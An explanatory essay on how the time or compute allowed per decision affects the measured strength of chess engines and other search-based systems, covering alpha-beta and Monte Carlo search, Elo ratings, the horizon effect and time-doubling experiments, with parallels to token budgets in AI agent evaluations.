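# How the time allowed per decision changes the measured strength of a search-based system

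## Search, thinking time and how strength is measured

A chess engine is a program that searches positions and proposes moves, and the quality of its moves depends on how long it may search. Given the same position on the same computer, an engine may choose three different moves if it searches for one second, three minutes and 48 hours. One second a move is a pace for very fast games between programs. Three minutes a move is the old tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours, which the Swedish Chess Computer Association used for the games behind *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019). Forty-eight hours for a single move is not unusual in correspondence chess, where games run for months. Series of games played at these three speeds may also give three different estimates of the engine's strength.

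By convention, testers usually fix a time control, the rule that sets how much thinking time a player has per move or for a run of moves. They play every game under it and publish one number per engine. That number is a good measure of the engine's strength at that speed, but readers can mistake it for the engine's strength at any speed. The same thing happens with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. In a June 2026 paper, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues warn that many evaluations of language models still report performance at one restrictive budget, so a low score may reflect the test's setup rather than what the model can do.

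### How a search-based system chooses

A search-based system is a program that chooses by generating and comparing possible continuations or attempts, so more computation can change its choice. Its budget per decision is the time or computation it may use for one move, answer or task.

In chess, the design of search-based systems goes back to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes it as two functions. A search function generates the positions that can follow from the current one, and an evaluation function scores each position at the edge of the search, with a positive number if the first player stands better. Search alone can't cover the whole game, because chess has about 10^47 positions and a computer that took one nanosecond for each would need about 3 × 10^30 years to go through them. The evaluation function also needs search, since it scores a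 position as it stands and doesn't account for the next few captures.

The program works backwards from the edge of the search, using a rule called minimax. It gives each position the highest value among its successors if the first player is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. Suppose White can play A or B. Black's replies lead to positions worth 3 and 6 after A, and 2 and 9 after B. Black would choose the 3 after A and the 2 after B, so White should play A. Once the program has found the reply worth 2, it can skip the one worth 9, because B is already worse than A. Skipping positions systematically in this way is called alpha-beta pruning.

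A node is one position that the program visits, and a ply is one move by one side. A plain search must go nine plies deep to find a forced mate in five moves, because the attacker makes five moves and the defender makes four. If every position allows w moves, a search of d plies ends in w^d positions, so with 30 moves per position, each further ply multiplies the work by 30. At best, alpha-beta pruning reduces w^d to its square root, so a program can examine a thousand final positions instead of a million, or search twice as deep with the same effort.

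The developers of Stockfish, the open-source chess engine that has dominated computer tournaments for years, explain that it searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, at each stage dropping or shortening branches that look unpromising and extending important ones. At high depths, version 15.1 considered on average only about 1.5 moves per ply. At that rate, a 50-ply search visits roughly 1.5^50, or 640 million, nodes. "Depth 50" therefore doesn't mean that the engine has checked everything within 50 plies. Stockfish misses some short mates that a plain search would have found at a lower depth, and it may return to the neglected branches only when given more time.

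An AI agent fits the same definition, though it generates lines of reasoning, pieces of code or whole attempts rather than the positions an engine generates. It can run a program, read the error and try again. For such a system, the decision is usually an entire task, and the budget is an amount of inference compute, meaning computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it.

### From games to ratings

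Chess players measure strength on a scale that Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the average score between them, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. To get from a result to a rating difference, one solves for D:

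D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scored 19 + 39.5 = 58.5 points out of 100, so E is 0.585, E / (1 − E) is 1.41, and D is about 60 Elo points.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating in a pool of players would leave its predictions unchanged. In 2000 the Swedish association lowered its computers' ratings by 100 points because the top ratings looked too high compared with those of human grandmasters, although no program had become weaker. Ratings from two pools whose members never play each other are therefore not comparable.

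People still compare ratings from different lists. In *Real engine ELO*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, De Billoëz (2026) noticed that Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3800 points on a list of blitz games (a few minutes per side) but 3600 on a list of slower, "rapid" games, and concluded that at least one figure must be wrong. Taken literally, the figures would mean that the engine plays worse with more time. John Kominek, who measures engines as a hobby, replied that both lists are sound. They are "two unconnected pools of players", and each describes how its own members perform relative to one another.

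Even within a single list, ratings can mislead when too few games link the players. Kominek recalled a January 2023 experiment in which engines played all opponents at up to 2^18 nodes per move, but above that level each version of Stockfish played only itself at different budgets. Ratings calculated from these games put versions 10 and 11 above 4000 points at the largest budgets, and the newer versions 12 to 15.1 at around 3600. They also put version 10 ahead of version 11, but when Kominek later matched those two directly at 2^29 nodes per move, version 11 scored 55.6% over 648 games. A reliable rating at a large budget therefore requires games between different players at that budget, which take a lot of computing time.

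The Stockfish developers expect to need tens of thousands of games to measure small differences between top engines. At two minutes per side plus one second a move, a game of 40 moves takes at most five and a half minutes, and one computer can play 10,000 of them in a little over five weeks. At 48 hours a move, a single such game can last 160 days. Most testing therefore uses very fast games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* defends this practice by arguing that the number of games matters more than their length, but concedes that relative strength does not strictly carry over from one time control to another. In 2026, the Stockfish developers announced that version 19 gains "up to 44 points" on version 18. The "up to" matters because the difference depends on the conditions of the match, including the time control.

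### Units of budget, and why testers count in doublings

Clock time is the most natural unit but the least portable, since a faster computer does more in a second. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) group therefore sets its time limits relative to a reference machine. Its slower list allows the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on a specific Intel processor, and testers with other hardware run Stockfish 10 as a benchmark to find the equivalent time on theirs. The blitz list uses the same reference processor and allows two minutes per game plus one second per move. Ferdy dates this rule to January 2020 in *CCRL Blitz conditions*.

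A limit on nodes removes the effect of hardware from the comparison, but the work per node varies between engines. Stockfish evaluates a position in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor, while the rival engine Leela Chess Zero uses a much larger neural network that needs a graphics card. Node limits are therefore useful mainly for comparing an engine with itself or with its close relatives. Search depth is an even worse basis for comparing engines, because each programmer counts it differently. One contributor to the forum thread *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?* points out that anyone can reach a huge depth by pruning recklessly.

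Budgets for language models are usually measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A token budget is the number of tokens a model may read and write while attempting a task. Some testers instead count turns, meaning steps of interaction. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has also calculated the cost of each successful run. Cost allows very different systems to be compared, but prices change from month to month for reasons unrelated to capability. Clock time is also a flawed measure, because a model's speed depends heavily on the company that hosts it.

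Whatever the unit, thinking times are better compared by ratio than by difference. An extra minute matters a great deal to a one-second search but very little to a two-day one, because the search tree grows exponentially with depth. If a search of d plies visits w^d nodes, where w is the number of moves per ply, then a search of N nodes reaches a depth of log N / log w, and each doubling of N adds the same amount of depth. If Stockfish's figure of 1.5 moves per ply holds, a doubling adds about 1.7 plies, whether it takes the engine from one second to two or from 24 hours to 48.

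Going from one second to three minutes takes 7.5 doublings of thinking time, and going from three minutes to 48 hours takes another 9.9. Three minutes is about a thousandth of 48 hours, yet on a scale of doublings it lies more than two-fifths of the way from one second to 48 hours. Kominek uses the same scale to give rough figures for powerful tournament hardware, with 2^25 nodes per move for the fastest games, 2^31 for blitz, 2^34 for rapid and 2^37 for classical play. Software improvements can also be measured in doublings. The Stockfish developers say that version 17 analyses at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality, which is equivalent to at least two and a half doublings.

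A budget curve plots measured performance against the budget, usually on a logarithmic scale. Kominek suggests viewing rating lists at different speeds as vertical slices through one graph. AISI arrived at the same picture for AI models in July 2026, after testing them at token budgets from low to high. Testers had usually scored each model only once. A test at one budget gives a single point on the curve, so the slope remains unknown.

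### Three meanings of "horizon"

The word "horizon" has three meanings in this field, and they are easy to confuse because two of them come in hours and minutes.

In a chess program, the search horizon is the depth, measured in plies, at which the search stops and the evaluation function scores the position reached. It is specific to a single search of a single position. An engine can make a mistake because the decisive consequence lies just beyond the horizon, an error that Hans Berliner named the horizon effect.

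The evaluation horizon of a test is the largest budget per decision that the test allows, and so the longest thinking time its result applies to. A match at three minutes a move has an evaluation horizon of about three minutes, even if the engines search 40 plies deep.

The task-completion time horizon belongs to an AI model, and its unit is human working time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, state the definition exactly. Let p(t) be the probability that a given AI solves a task that takes a skilled human time t, and assume that p falls as t rises. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) equals 0.5. METR's original method fits the curve

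log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

to the AI's successes and failures, and the left side is zero at p = 0.5, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For GPT-4 it comes to about four minutes. How long the AI itself worked appears nowhere in the formula.

A time horizon of five hours means that the AI can replace five hours of serial human labour with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). Many readers have taken it to mean that the AI can work alone for five hours, but the AI usually finishes much faster. These tests also have an evaluation horizon, because each run has a token limit and a time limit, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but the headline number does not show it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives both the token budget and the difficulty of the work, measured in human time. It estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per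 task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. A larger token budget might well have produced a longer time horizon from the same model.

### Chess at days per move

Correspondence chess is the natural place to look for evidence about very large time budgets. Players in different places send each other their moves, once by post and now mostly through a web server. They have days for each move and often play many games at once, and a high-level game can last more than a year. Chess.com and the United States Chess Federation forbid engines in their correspondence events, but the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them, even in its world championship. Each competitor in an ICCF event is therefore a human-engine team, in which a person directs one or more engines and makes the final choice of move. Most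 of the thinking time is computer time, and the person decides which positions to spend it on.

A player who wants to leave a chess engine running for two days has to choose one using published ratings from games played at a few seconds or minutes a move. Similarly, an evaluator may have tested an AI agent at 2.5 million tokens and want to know what it might do with 100 million. Both have to infer performance at one budget from a score at another. More time helps, but it may help some engines more than others, so the engine that leads the blitz list may be the wrong choice for a two-day search.

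## How extra thinking time changes the chosen move

Extra thinking time affects a game only if it leads the engine to play a different move. If the engine chooses the same move after one second and after two days, the longer search only makes its score for the position more reliable. The value of a longer search therefore depends on how often it changes the move and whether the new move is better.

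### Searching one ply deeper at a time

The depth an engine will reach within its time limit isn't known in advance, so engines such as Stockfish use iterative deepening. They search to depth 1, then start again and search to depth 2, then 3, and so on. They save the best move from each pass and play the most recent one when time runs out.

Starting again repeats earlier work, but the early passes are short. If each pass takes twice as long as the one before, all the earlier passes together take about as long as the last. They also speed up the last one. Alpha-beta pruning skips the most positions when the engine searches the best move first, because every other move then has a high score to beat. The previous pass supplies a good candidate for that first move. The engine also stores the positions it has already searched in a hash table, so it can look up the result when a different order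 of moves leads to the same position.

Many engines save more time by assuming that the first move they search is the best. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) describes this technique, called principal variation search. The engine gives every other move a quick, restricted search to establish only whether it can match the first move, then fully searches any move that can. Searching one ply deeper changes the choice if the first move's score drops below another move's, or if another move's score rises above it. Otherwise the choice stays the same.

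### Why depth grows with the logarithm of time

If each extra ply multiplies the search time by b, then x extra plies multiply it by b^x. An engine that gets T times as long can therefore go deeper until b^x = T, which gives

x = log T / log b

With b = 2, every doubling of time adds one ply, so going from one second to 48 hours adds about 17.

Current engines do much better than that. *Useful data*, a page of measurements by the Stockfish developers, lists how many nodes each version visited to reach each depth from the starting position. Version 17 needed 631,058 nodes for depth 20 and 422,735,554 for depth 50. The count grew 670-fold over 30 plies, so b, the average growth per ply, is the thirtieth root of 670, or about 1.24. If the engine visits nodes at a steady speed, doubling the time adds log 2 / log 1.24, or 3.2 plies. Increasing the time from one second to three minutes adds about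 24 plies. Increasing it further to 48 hours would add another 32, assuming the same rate holds well beyond depth 50, where the measurements end.

The developers' figure of about 1.5 moves per ply is an average over the whole search, including the first few plies, where the number of nodes grows fastest. It understates how much depth a doubling adds at high depth, because the next ply there takes only about a quarter more nodes. The increase also varies a lot from ply to ply. In the same run, version 17 needed 2% more nodes to get from depth 39 to depth 40, but its node count more than doubled between depths 48 and 49.

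An engine lowers b by leaving more moves out of its search, so it can miss good ones. Version 10 needed about 338 times as many nodes as version 17 to reach depth 49, but the two versions didn't examine the same tree. In another test, the developers made Stockfish work out its two best moves at every turn instead of one, which forces it to search more broadly. This gained 46 Elo points at a fixed depth of 18 plies but lost 97 at a fixed time, because the broader search didn't get as deep. Pruning does discard some good moves, but the extra depth more than makes up for them.

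### Tree search guided by a neural network

Leela Chess Zero and DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search. This method adds one position to the tree per visit and selects which part to explore next each time, rather than searching the tree one ply at a time. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes the procedure for a small program of this kind that Braun trained in two and a half days on eight graphics processors.

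The program's neural network produces two things for any position: a probability for each legal move, and an expected result between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Each visit starts from the current position and works down the tree, always taking the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant that Braun sets to 1.5. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, while the second favours moves that the network rates highly and shrinks as a move gets more visits. When a visit reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there. When the search ends, the program normally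 plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.1. After 100 visits, 90 have gone to A and 4 to B. The search has found a good reply to A, so A's average has fallen to 0, while B's is 0.2. The formula gives A a value of 0 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 91, or about 0.1, and B a value of 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 5, or 0.5, so the next visit goes to B. If the averages stay the same and no other move scores higher, the 86 visits after that also go to B, which then has more visits than A and becomes the program's choice. A program that stopped at 150 visits would still have played A, even though it had already found the good reply.

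That delay is specific to Monte Carlo tree search. Plaat explains that alpha-beta search passes the best or worst score up the tree, while Monte Carlo tree search passes up an average. In alpha-beta search, a single refutation changes a move's score as soon as the search finds it. Monte Carlo tree search has to visit the refutation often enough to pull the move's average down, and then visit a rival move enough times for it to catch up.

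Extra visits matter most for moves that look bad at first. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) compared moves that people had labelled brilliant with other good moves. After 10 nodes, the search gave the brilliant moves a lower chance of winning than the others, but with more nodes their scores rose and peaked higher. Braun found that the program chose the same move at 600 visits as at 10,000 in only 72.4% of positions. The changes were improvements on the whole, since with the same network and opponent the program scored 32% at 200 visits a move and 75% at 1,600. Extra search helped most in positions that were still contested, with visits moderately concentrated on a few moves. It did little where the game was already decided or where visits were spread thinly over many moves.

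### How often the preferred move changes

In 1985 Monty Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University, proposed that the rate at which an engine changes its mind predicts how much strength it gains from searching deeper. Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, give the hypothesis as

RI(d + 1) = RI(d) × BC(d + 1) / BC(d)

where RI(d + 1) is the rating improvement from searching d + 1 plies instead of d, and BC(d) is the share of positions in which the best move at depth d differs from the best move at depth d − 1. If that share falls from 20% to 18%, the next ply should bring nine-tenths of the previous ply's gain.

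Ernst Heinz, who wrote the engine DarkThought, objected that a program could switch back and forth between a few good moves forever without playing any better. He therefore also counted "fresh" best moves, which the program had not preferred at any earlier depth. In Heinz (1999), DarkThought searched 343 positions to 14 plies, and Heinz compared the results with an earlier run by the engine Crafty. At depths of 11 to 14 plies, each further ply still changed the best move in 16% of searches on average, and 30% to 50% of the new moves were fresh. The rate of best-move changes showed no clear decline, apart from a drop to 13.7% at DarkThought's last ply.

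Larger samples did show a decline. In *New Results in Deep-Search Behaviour*, Steenhuisen (2005) had Crafty search 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies and found that the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth. Guid and Bratko then had Crafty and the stronger engine Rybka search each of more than 40,000 positions from world championship matches to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. The table shows their results for positions that the engine scored as close to level (a lead of less than one pawn) and for those it scored as decided (two pawns or more). The last column is their rate of change multiplied by the share of changes that were fresh.

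| Engine and positions | Best move changed at ply 3 | Best move changed at ply 12 | Fresh best move at ply 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, close to level | 36.0% | 23.2% | 7.5% |
| Crafty, decided | 37.4% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Rybka, close to level | 28.6% | 19.0% | 6.5% |
| Rybka, decided | 22.4% | 12.2% | 4.5% |

Most late changes returned to a move that the engine had chosen earlier in the search. In about a third of Crafty's changes at ply 12, it went back to its choice from two plies earlier. In *Experimental Results*, Heinz attributes such swings to several good moves with nearly equal scores, and in those cases it hardly matters which one the engine plays. Rybka changed its move less often than Crafty at every depth. Guid and Bratko attribute this to Rybka's better evaluation function, which let it find the right move sooner. The comparison is a little unreliable because a 12-ply search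 may not be the same in both engines.

How often a deeper search changes the best move depends as much on the choice of positions as on the engine. Ed Schröder kept a running count for the engine Rebel and reported in *The law of diminishing returns* (2002) that new best moves appeared in under 2% of cases from 16 plies on, far below Heinz's 16%. One likely reason is that an engine on a clock reaches 16 plies mostly in simple positions, where the best move is already clear.

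Modern engines search much deeper, but at the depths people commonly use, further search can still change their choice of move. *Matilda* (2026) compared Stockfish's choices at depths 14 and 21 in 89,692 positions from games by highly rated players and found that they matched in 67.8% of positions. Based on version 17's node counts, the deeper search took about 15 times as many nodes. Braun's program changed its move in 28% of positions when its visits rose 17-fold, so two very different kinds of search changed their moves about equally often for a similar increase in budget.

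There is little evidence at greater depths. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) used Stockfish 17.1 to look for the most unbalanced starting positions in Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces. The large advantages found at depth 10 were mostly artefacts of shallow search, and the list of most unbalanced positions was still changing between depths 30 and 40. *Thinking About Chess Engine Search Depth* (2023) examined nine positions from the 15th move of ICCF correspondence games. In seven, Stockfish had settled on its depth-50 move much earlier. In the other two, the scores of the shallower choices were close to that of the final one. Nine positions are too few to establish a rate, but they fit the pattern of the larger samples, in which longer searches usually choose the same move as shorter ones.

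A program can switch back and forth between moves as it searches deeper. Guid, Pérez and Bratko show a position from the 1961 world championship match between Mikhail Botvinnik and Mikhail Tal. Crafty chose to capture on d5 at every depth from 2 to 7, then a rook move at depth 8, the capture again at 9, another rook move at 10, the capture at 11 and a knight retreat at 12. Tal played the knight retreat and went on to win. In a position examined in jomega's *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, Stockfish 14 found the recommended queen move at depth 15, had dropped it by depth 22 and returned to it at depth 24. A user who gave it enough time to reach depth 22 but not depth 24 would have got a worse move, by the test's standard, than one who stopped it at depth 15.

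### The horizon effect

The chosen move sometimes changes abruptly, when the search first reaches a decisive event. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence champion, attributed the horizon effect to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules that end the search. An engine can treat a loss as avoided when it has only delayed the loss until after the search stops.

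ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* reproduces an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis. White has a bishop on a4, and Black's queenside pawns are about to trap it. A human player sees at once that the bishop is lost. An early program that searched three plies would examine a line in which the bishop retreats to b3, Black's pawn advances to c4, and the bishop captures that pawn. The search ends there, with White having just won a pawn, so it misses Black's capture of the bishop on the fourth ply.

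The encyclopaedia article *Horizon effect* describes Berliner's two forms of the error. In the negative form, as with the bishop, the engine delays a loss it can't prevent, often giving up something else in the process. In the positive form, it takes a gain too early because the better moment lies beyond the horizon.

The usual remedies are to keep searching captures until the position is quiet, and to search further after a check. *What is horizon effect?* (Hyatt, 2006) explains the second. A player whose queen is trapped can keep giving check. Each check and its forced reply use up two plies, so enough checks push the capture of the queen beyond the search depth. Hyatt's program Crafty searches one ply deeper whenever a move gives check, so that checks can't use up the depth.

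More time is another remedy, and far less is needed than before. Each delaying move and its reply postpone the bad outcome by two plies, so the engine must search two plies deeper to see it. For a plain alpha-beta search with 30 moves per position, that takes 30 times as much work even with perfect move ordering. At Stockfish 17's rate, it takes about 1.5 times as much. According to ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, it is now almost impossible to trick an engine with positions like Berliner's.

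Deep, quiet moves can still take an engine a long time to find, so in some positions it will choose a different move with two days to think than with three minutes. One much-discussed example is a bishop move to g5 that AlphaZero played. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero: The 10 Top Shots* recalled that Stockfish 8 took 45 hours on a four-core computer to find it, at a depth of 51 plies. At 20 plies, an engine ranked the move seventh, about a quarter of a pawn behind its first choice. A printout from a faster machine shows the move in first place at depth 52, after 2 hours 20 minutes and 193 billion nodes.

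### What limits the gain

Every score in the search ultimately comes from the evaluation function. If the function misjudges a kind of position that most lines end in, a deeper search only reaches more positions of that kind. Endgame tablebases, which contain the exact result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, roughly indicate the size of such errors. In the Stockfish developers' tests, six-piece tablebases added 16.5 Elo points to version 9 in very fast games but only 2.7 to version 15. The gain dropped by more than half with version 12, which introduced a neural network for evaluation.

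Blockaded positions, which chess players call fortresses, are the hardest case. Suppose White is a bishop ahead, but the pawns are locked and neither the bishop nor the king can get through. The evaluation function counts the extra bishop and gives White a large advantage. White can shuffle pieces around without losing anything, so the score stays high as the search deepens. The rules allow a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 plies away. Even at b = 1.24, going from depth 50 to depth 100 takes about 50,000 times as many nodes. A human player recognises the draw by noticing that White has no way in. This reasoning covers all possible moves at once, which a line-by-line search cannot do.

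Memory limits long searches in particular. When the hash table fills up, the engine overwrites earlier results and then repeats work it has already done. The Stockfish developers tested version 15.1 with tables of different sizes. At one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds a move, cutting the table from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered its rating by 48 Elo points. With four times as much time, cutting it from 256 megabytes to 1 lowered its rating by 95 points. They advise keeping the table less than about 30% full, and suggest 64 megabytes for the one-minute games on one processor thread, in which an engine spends roughly a second and a half per move. If the need for memory keeps growing in proportion to the time, a 48-hour search on one thread would need about seven terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. An engine that runs for days therefore has a full table for most of that time and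 gains less from each extra hour than the depth formula predicts.

More processors also can't fully replace thinking time. Stockfish gained 179 Elo points by going from one thread to eight at the same time limit, but 218 by keeping one thread and searching for eight times as long. Parallel threads duplicate some work and do some that another thread's result makes unnecessary. This loss shrinks as the time budget grows. Stockfish's developers put the efficiency of 64 threads at about 50% in very short searches, and extrapolate that even 300 threads could be 80% efficient at the time limits of major engine tournaments. More threads may also widen the search instead of deepening it. In the forum discussion *Elo gain by core doubling* (2020), Henk Drost pointed out that when Stockfish 11 went from 64 to 128 threads, its speed rose by about half and its play improved, but its average depth fell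 slightly.

Monte Carlo tree search has a similar problem, because visits that run in parallel can't use one another's results. Braun estimates that at 1,000 visits a move, running 16 visits at once made matches about 11 times faster but lowered strength by 45 Elo points, a difference too small for those matches to establish firmly. At 100 visits a move, the estimated loss was 235 points.

### A fixed allowance or a bank of time

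Some tests give an engine the same time for every move. Most competitive games give each player a total time, such as two hours for 40 moves, and let the player decide how to divide it. An engine usually plays more strongly when it can divide the same total itself, because some positions gain more from extra search than others.

In a simple model, t minutes of search improve a decision by a × log2 t, where a is large for difficult positions and small for easy ones. Suppose a player has 8 minutes for two moves, one with a = 3 and one with a = 1. With 4 minutes for each, the total gain is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. With 6 minutes for the difficult move and 2 for the easy one, it is 3 × 2.58 + 1 × 1, or about 8.75. The player would need about 14% more time to gain as much from equal shares. In this model, the best division gives each position time in proportion to its a. A forced recapture has an a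 of zero, so it should get no time, but a fixed allowance per move gives it as much time as a critical move.

Stockfish extends its search if its preferred move keeps changing from one depth to the next or if that move's score is falling. In September 2020 its developers doubled the weight given to recent changes of move. Over 101,928 fast games, the version with the new rule won 11,995 and lost 11,698, with the rest drawn, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200916-1856* (2020). That is a gain of about one Elo point, but it measures only an adjustment to an existing rule, not the value of having a bank of time.

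Obvious stopping rules can go wrong. Braun considered ending a search early once most of the visits had gone to one move, and found that such a rule tended to stop in just the contested positions where more search helped most. A trained predictor did better. With slightly fewer visits on average, it came as close to the results of a deep search as a uniform budget about 18% larger would have. (Braun dropped it anyway, because the program learned less from games played this way.)

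Professional players divide their time in much the same way. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 tournament games. The players thought longer in complex positions and moved faster when they were far ahead or far behind. They also played worse when they had little time left. The main danger of a time bank is therefore that a player who uses too much of it early may have to rush the move that decides the game.

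## How many rating points each doubling of thinking time buys

A longer search changes an engine's move in a minority of positions, and many of those changes make little difference. To measure their combined effect, testers play a program against itself and give one side twice as much time. If that side scores 57%, it leads by 49 points under the Elo formula. The testers then double both time budgets and run another match. Adding up the leads from successive matches gives a budget curve.

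### How the experiment works

Both sides run the same program on the same hardware, so time is the only difference between them. Testers usually turn off pondering (thinking during the opponent's turn), because the side with less time could otherwise think during its opponent's long turns and remove much of its handicap. The games start from many different openings, because two copies of one program might otherwise play nearly the same game repeatedly. The two sides play each opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits from a position that favours White.

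Thousands of games are necessary because the effect is small compared with chance. Suppose the side with more time wins a share W of n games and draws a share D. Its score is s = W + D/2, and the 95% margin of error on that score is

1.96 × √((W + D/4 − s²) / n)

In a 3,000-game match with an even score and half the games drawn, the margin of error is ±1.3 percentage points, or about ±9 Elo points. Halving the margin takes four times as many games. The Stockfish developers' figure of 218 points for eight times as much thinking time comes from 1,000 games and has a margin of ±16 points.

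### Early experiments with search depth

Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, pioneered these experiments in 1982 by playing versions of Belle against each other, limiting their search depth (from 3 to 9 plies) instead of their time. Newborn had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. If each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, it equals about two and a half doublings and should add about 250 points. Thompson's results fitted this rule between 4 and 6 plies, but the gains were smaller at greater depths. Even so, Belle's strength rose almost linearly with depth, which surprised researchers who expected each extra ply to add much less than the last.

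Others repeated the experiment with different programs and games. Junghanns (1997) charts results for the checkers program Chinook and the Othello program Keyano. It also charts a chess series by Mysliwietz that gave one side twice the thinking time instead of a greater search depth, up to 2,048 seconds against 1,024.

In 2000, Heinz ran the first experiment to go beyond 9 plies with thousands of games in every match. The commercial engine Fritz 6 played 17,150 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies. In seven of the eight matches, one side searched one ply deeper than the other. The results showed diminishing returns from extra depth at the 95% confidence level.

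Gains per ply are hard to compare across decades because the extra time needed to search one more ply has changed. According to a reply in the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength*, an extra ply in a modern engine adds only about 50 points but often takes less than twice the time. Under Newborn's rule, an extra ply added five times as many points but multiplied the search time by five and a half. Gains per doubling of time have therefore changed much less than gains per ply.

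### Eight doublings of time

The best-known doubling series in chess is in *Doubling of time control*, a TalkChess forum thread by a tester called fastgm. fastgm ran Komodo 9.3, a commercial engine, on one core of an Intel i5-750 processor with 128 megabytes of hash memory. The fastest version had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the slowest had 2,560 seconds plus 25.6. Each match consisted of 3,000 games from 1,500 openings. The engine did not think during its opponent's turns or use endgame tablebases, and no game was stopped early as lost or drawn.

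The first doubling of thinking time added 144 Elo points and the eighth added 51. The running totals were 144, 277, 389, 490, 583, 656, 715 and 766. With 3,000 games per match, the margin of error is at most 14 points either way, far too small to explain the fall from 144 to 51. The last two gains, 59 and 51, are close enough that they may not really differ.

Komodo improved at every step, but by less each time. The shrinking numbers are differences between one time budget and the next, as Sven Schüle pointed out in the thread. He was replying to a reader who thought they proved the Elo system was flawed, because an engine obviously gets better with more time.

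fastgm later extracted the average search depths from the games. In the first match, the side with more time searched 1.96 plies deeper than its opponent, and in the last match 1.91 plies deeper. Doubling the time therefore bought almost the same extra depth throughout, as the logarithmic formula predicts. What changed was the value of that depth, which fell from about 73 points per ply to 27.

A second series comes from Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the variant's top-ranked human player 16–4. Before each move, Obscuro samples a few hundred of the positions consistent with its observations and builds a game tree from them. Until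 its time runs out, it alternates between solving the tree approximately and extending it.

Zhang and Sandholm also tested Obscuro over eight doublings, from a sixteenth of a second per move to 16 seconds, with 10,000 games per match. The side with twice the time scored 56.4% at the shortest times, a lead of about 45 Elo points, and 52.3% at the longest, a lead of about 16. The table shows both series. The times for Komodo are averages per move.

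| Doubling | Komodo 9.3, seconds per move | Elo gain | Obscuro, seconds per move | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 144 | 1/16 to 1/8 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 133 | 1/8 to 1/4 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 112 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 47 |
| 4 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 101 | 1/2 to 1 | 28 |
| 5 | 3.2 to 6.3 | 93 | 1 to 2 | 26 |
| 6 | 6.3 to 12.6 | 73 | 2 to 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 12.5 to 25 | 59 | 4 to 8 | 17 |
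| 8 | 25 to 50 | 51 | 8 to 16 | 16 |

Obscuro gained about 240 points in total, less than a third of Komodo's gain. Hidden information is probably part of the reason, since no amount of calculation reveals where the opponent's pieces are. Obscuro's gains fell in steps instead of steadily, but each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true decline may be smoother.

Komodo's gains shrank partly because more games end in draws when both sides play better. Draws can't explain the decline for Obscuro, because its share of draws stayed close to 15% from the third doubling on, while the gain per doubling fell from 47 points to 16.

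### Stronger engines gain less

In October 2021, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* applied the same method to 11 engines at 1 to 16 seconds per move. Here are four of the engines, with approximate ratings from the site's list.

| Engine | Rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
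| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Fruit, the weakest of the four, gained about as much from the last doubling as from the first. Stockfish 14 gained less than a third as much as Fruit even from the first doubling. Its gain per doubling rose from 15 points to 24 at the last doubling, but that increase is within the margin of error because the 16-second version played only 1,000 games, divided among four opponents.

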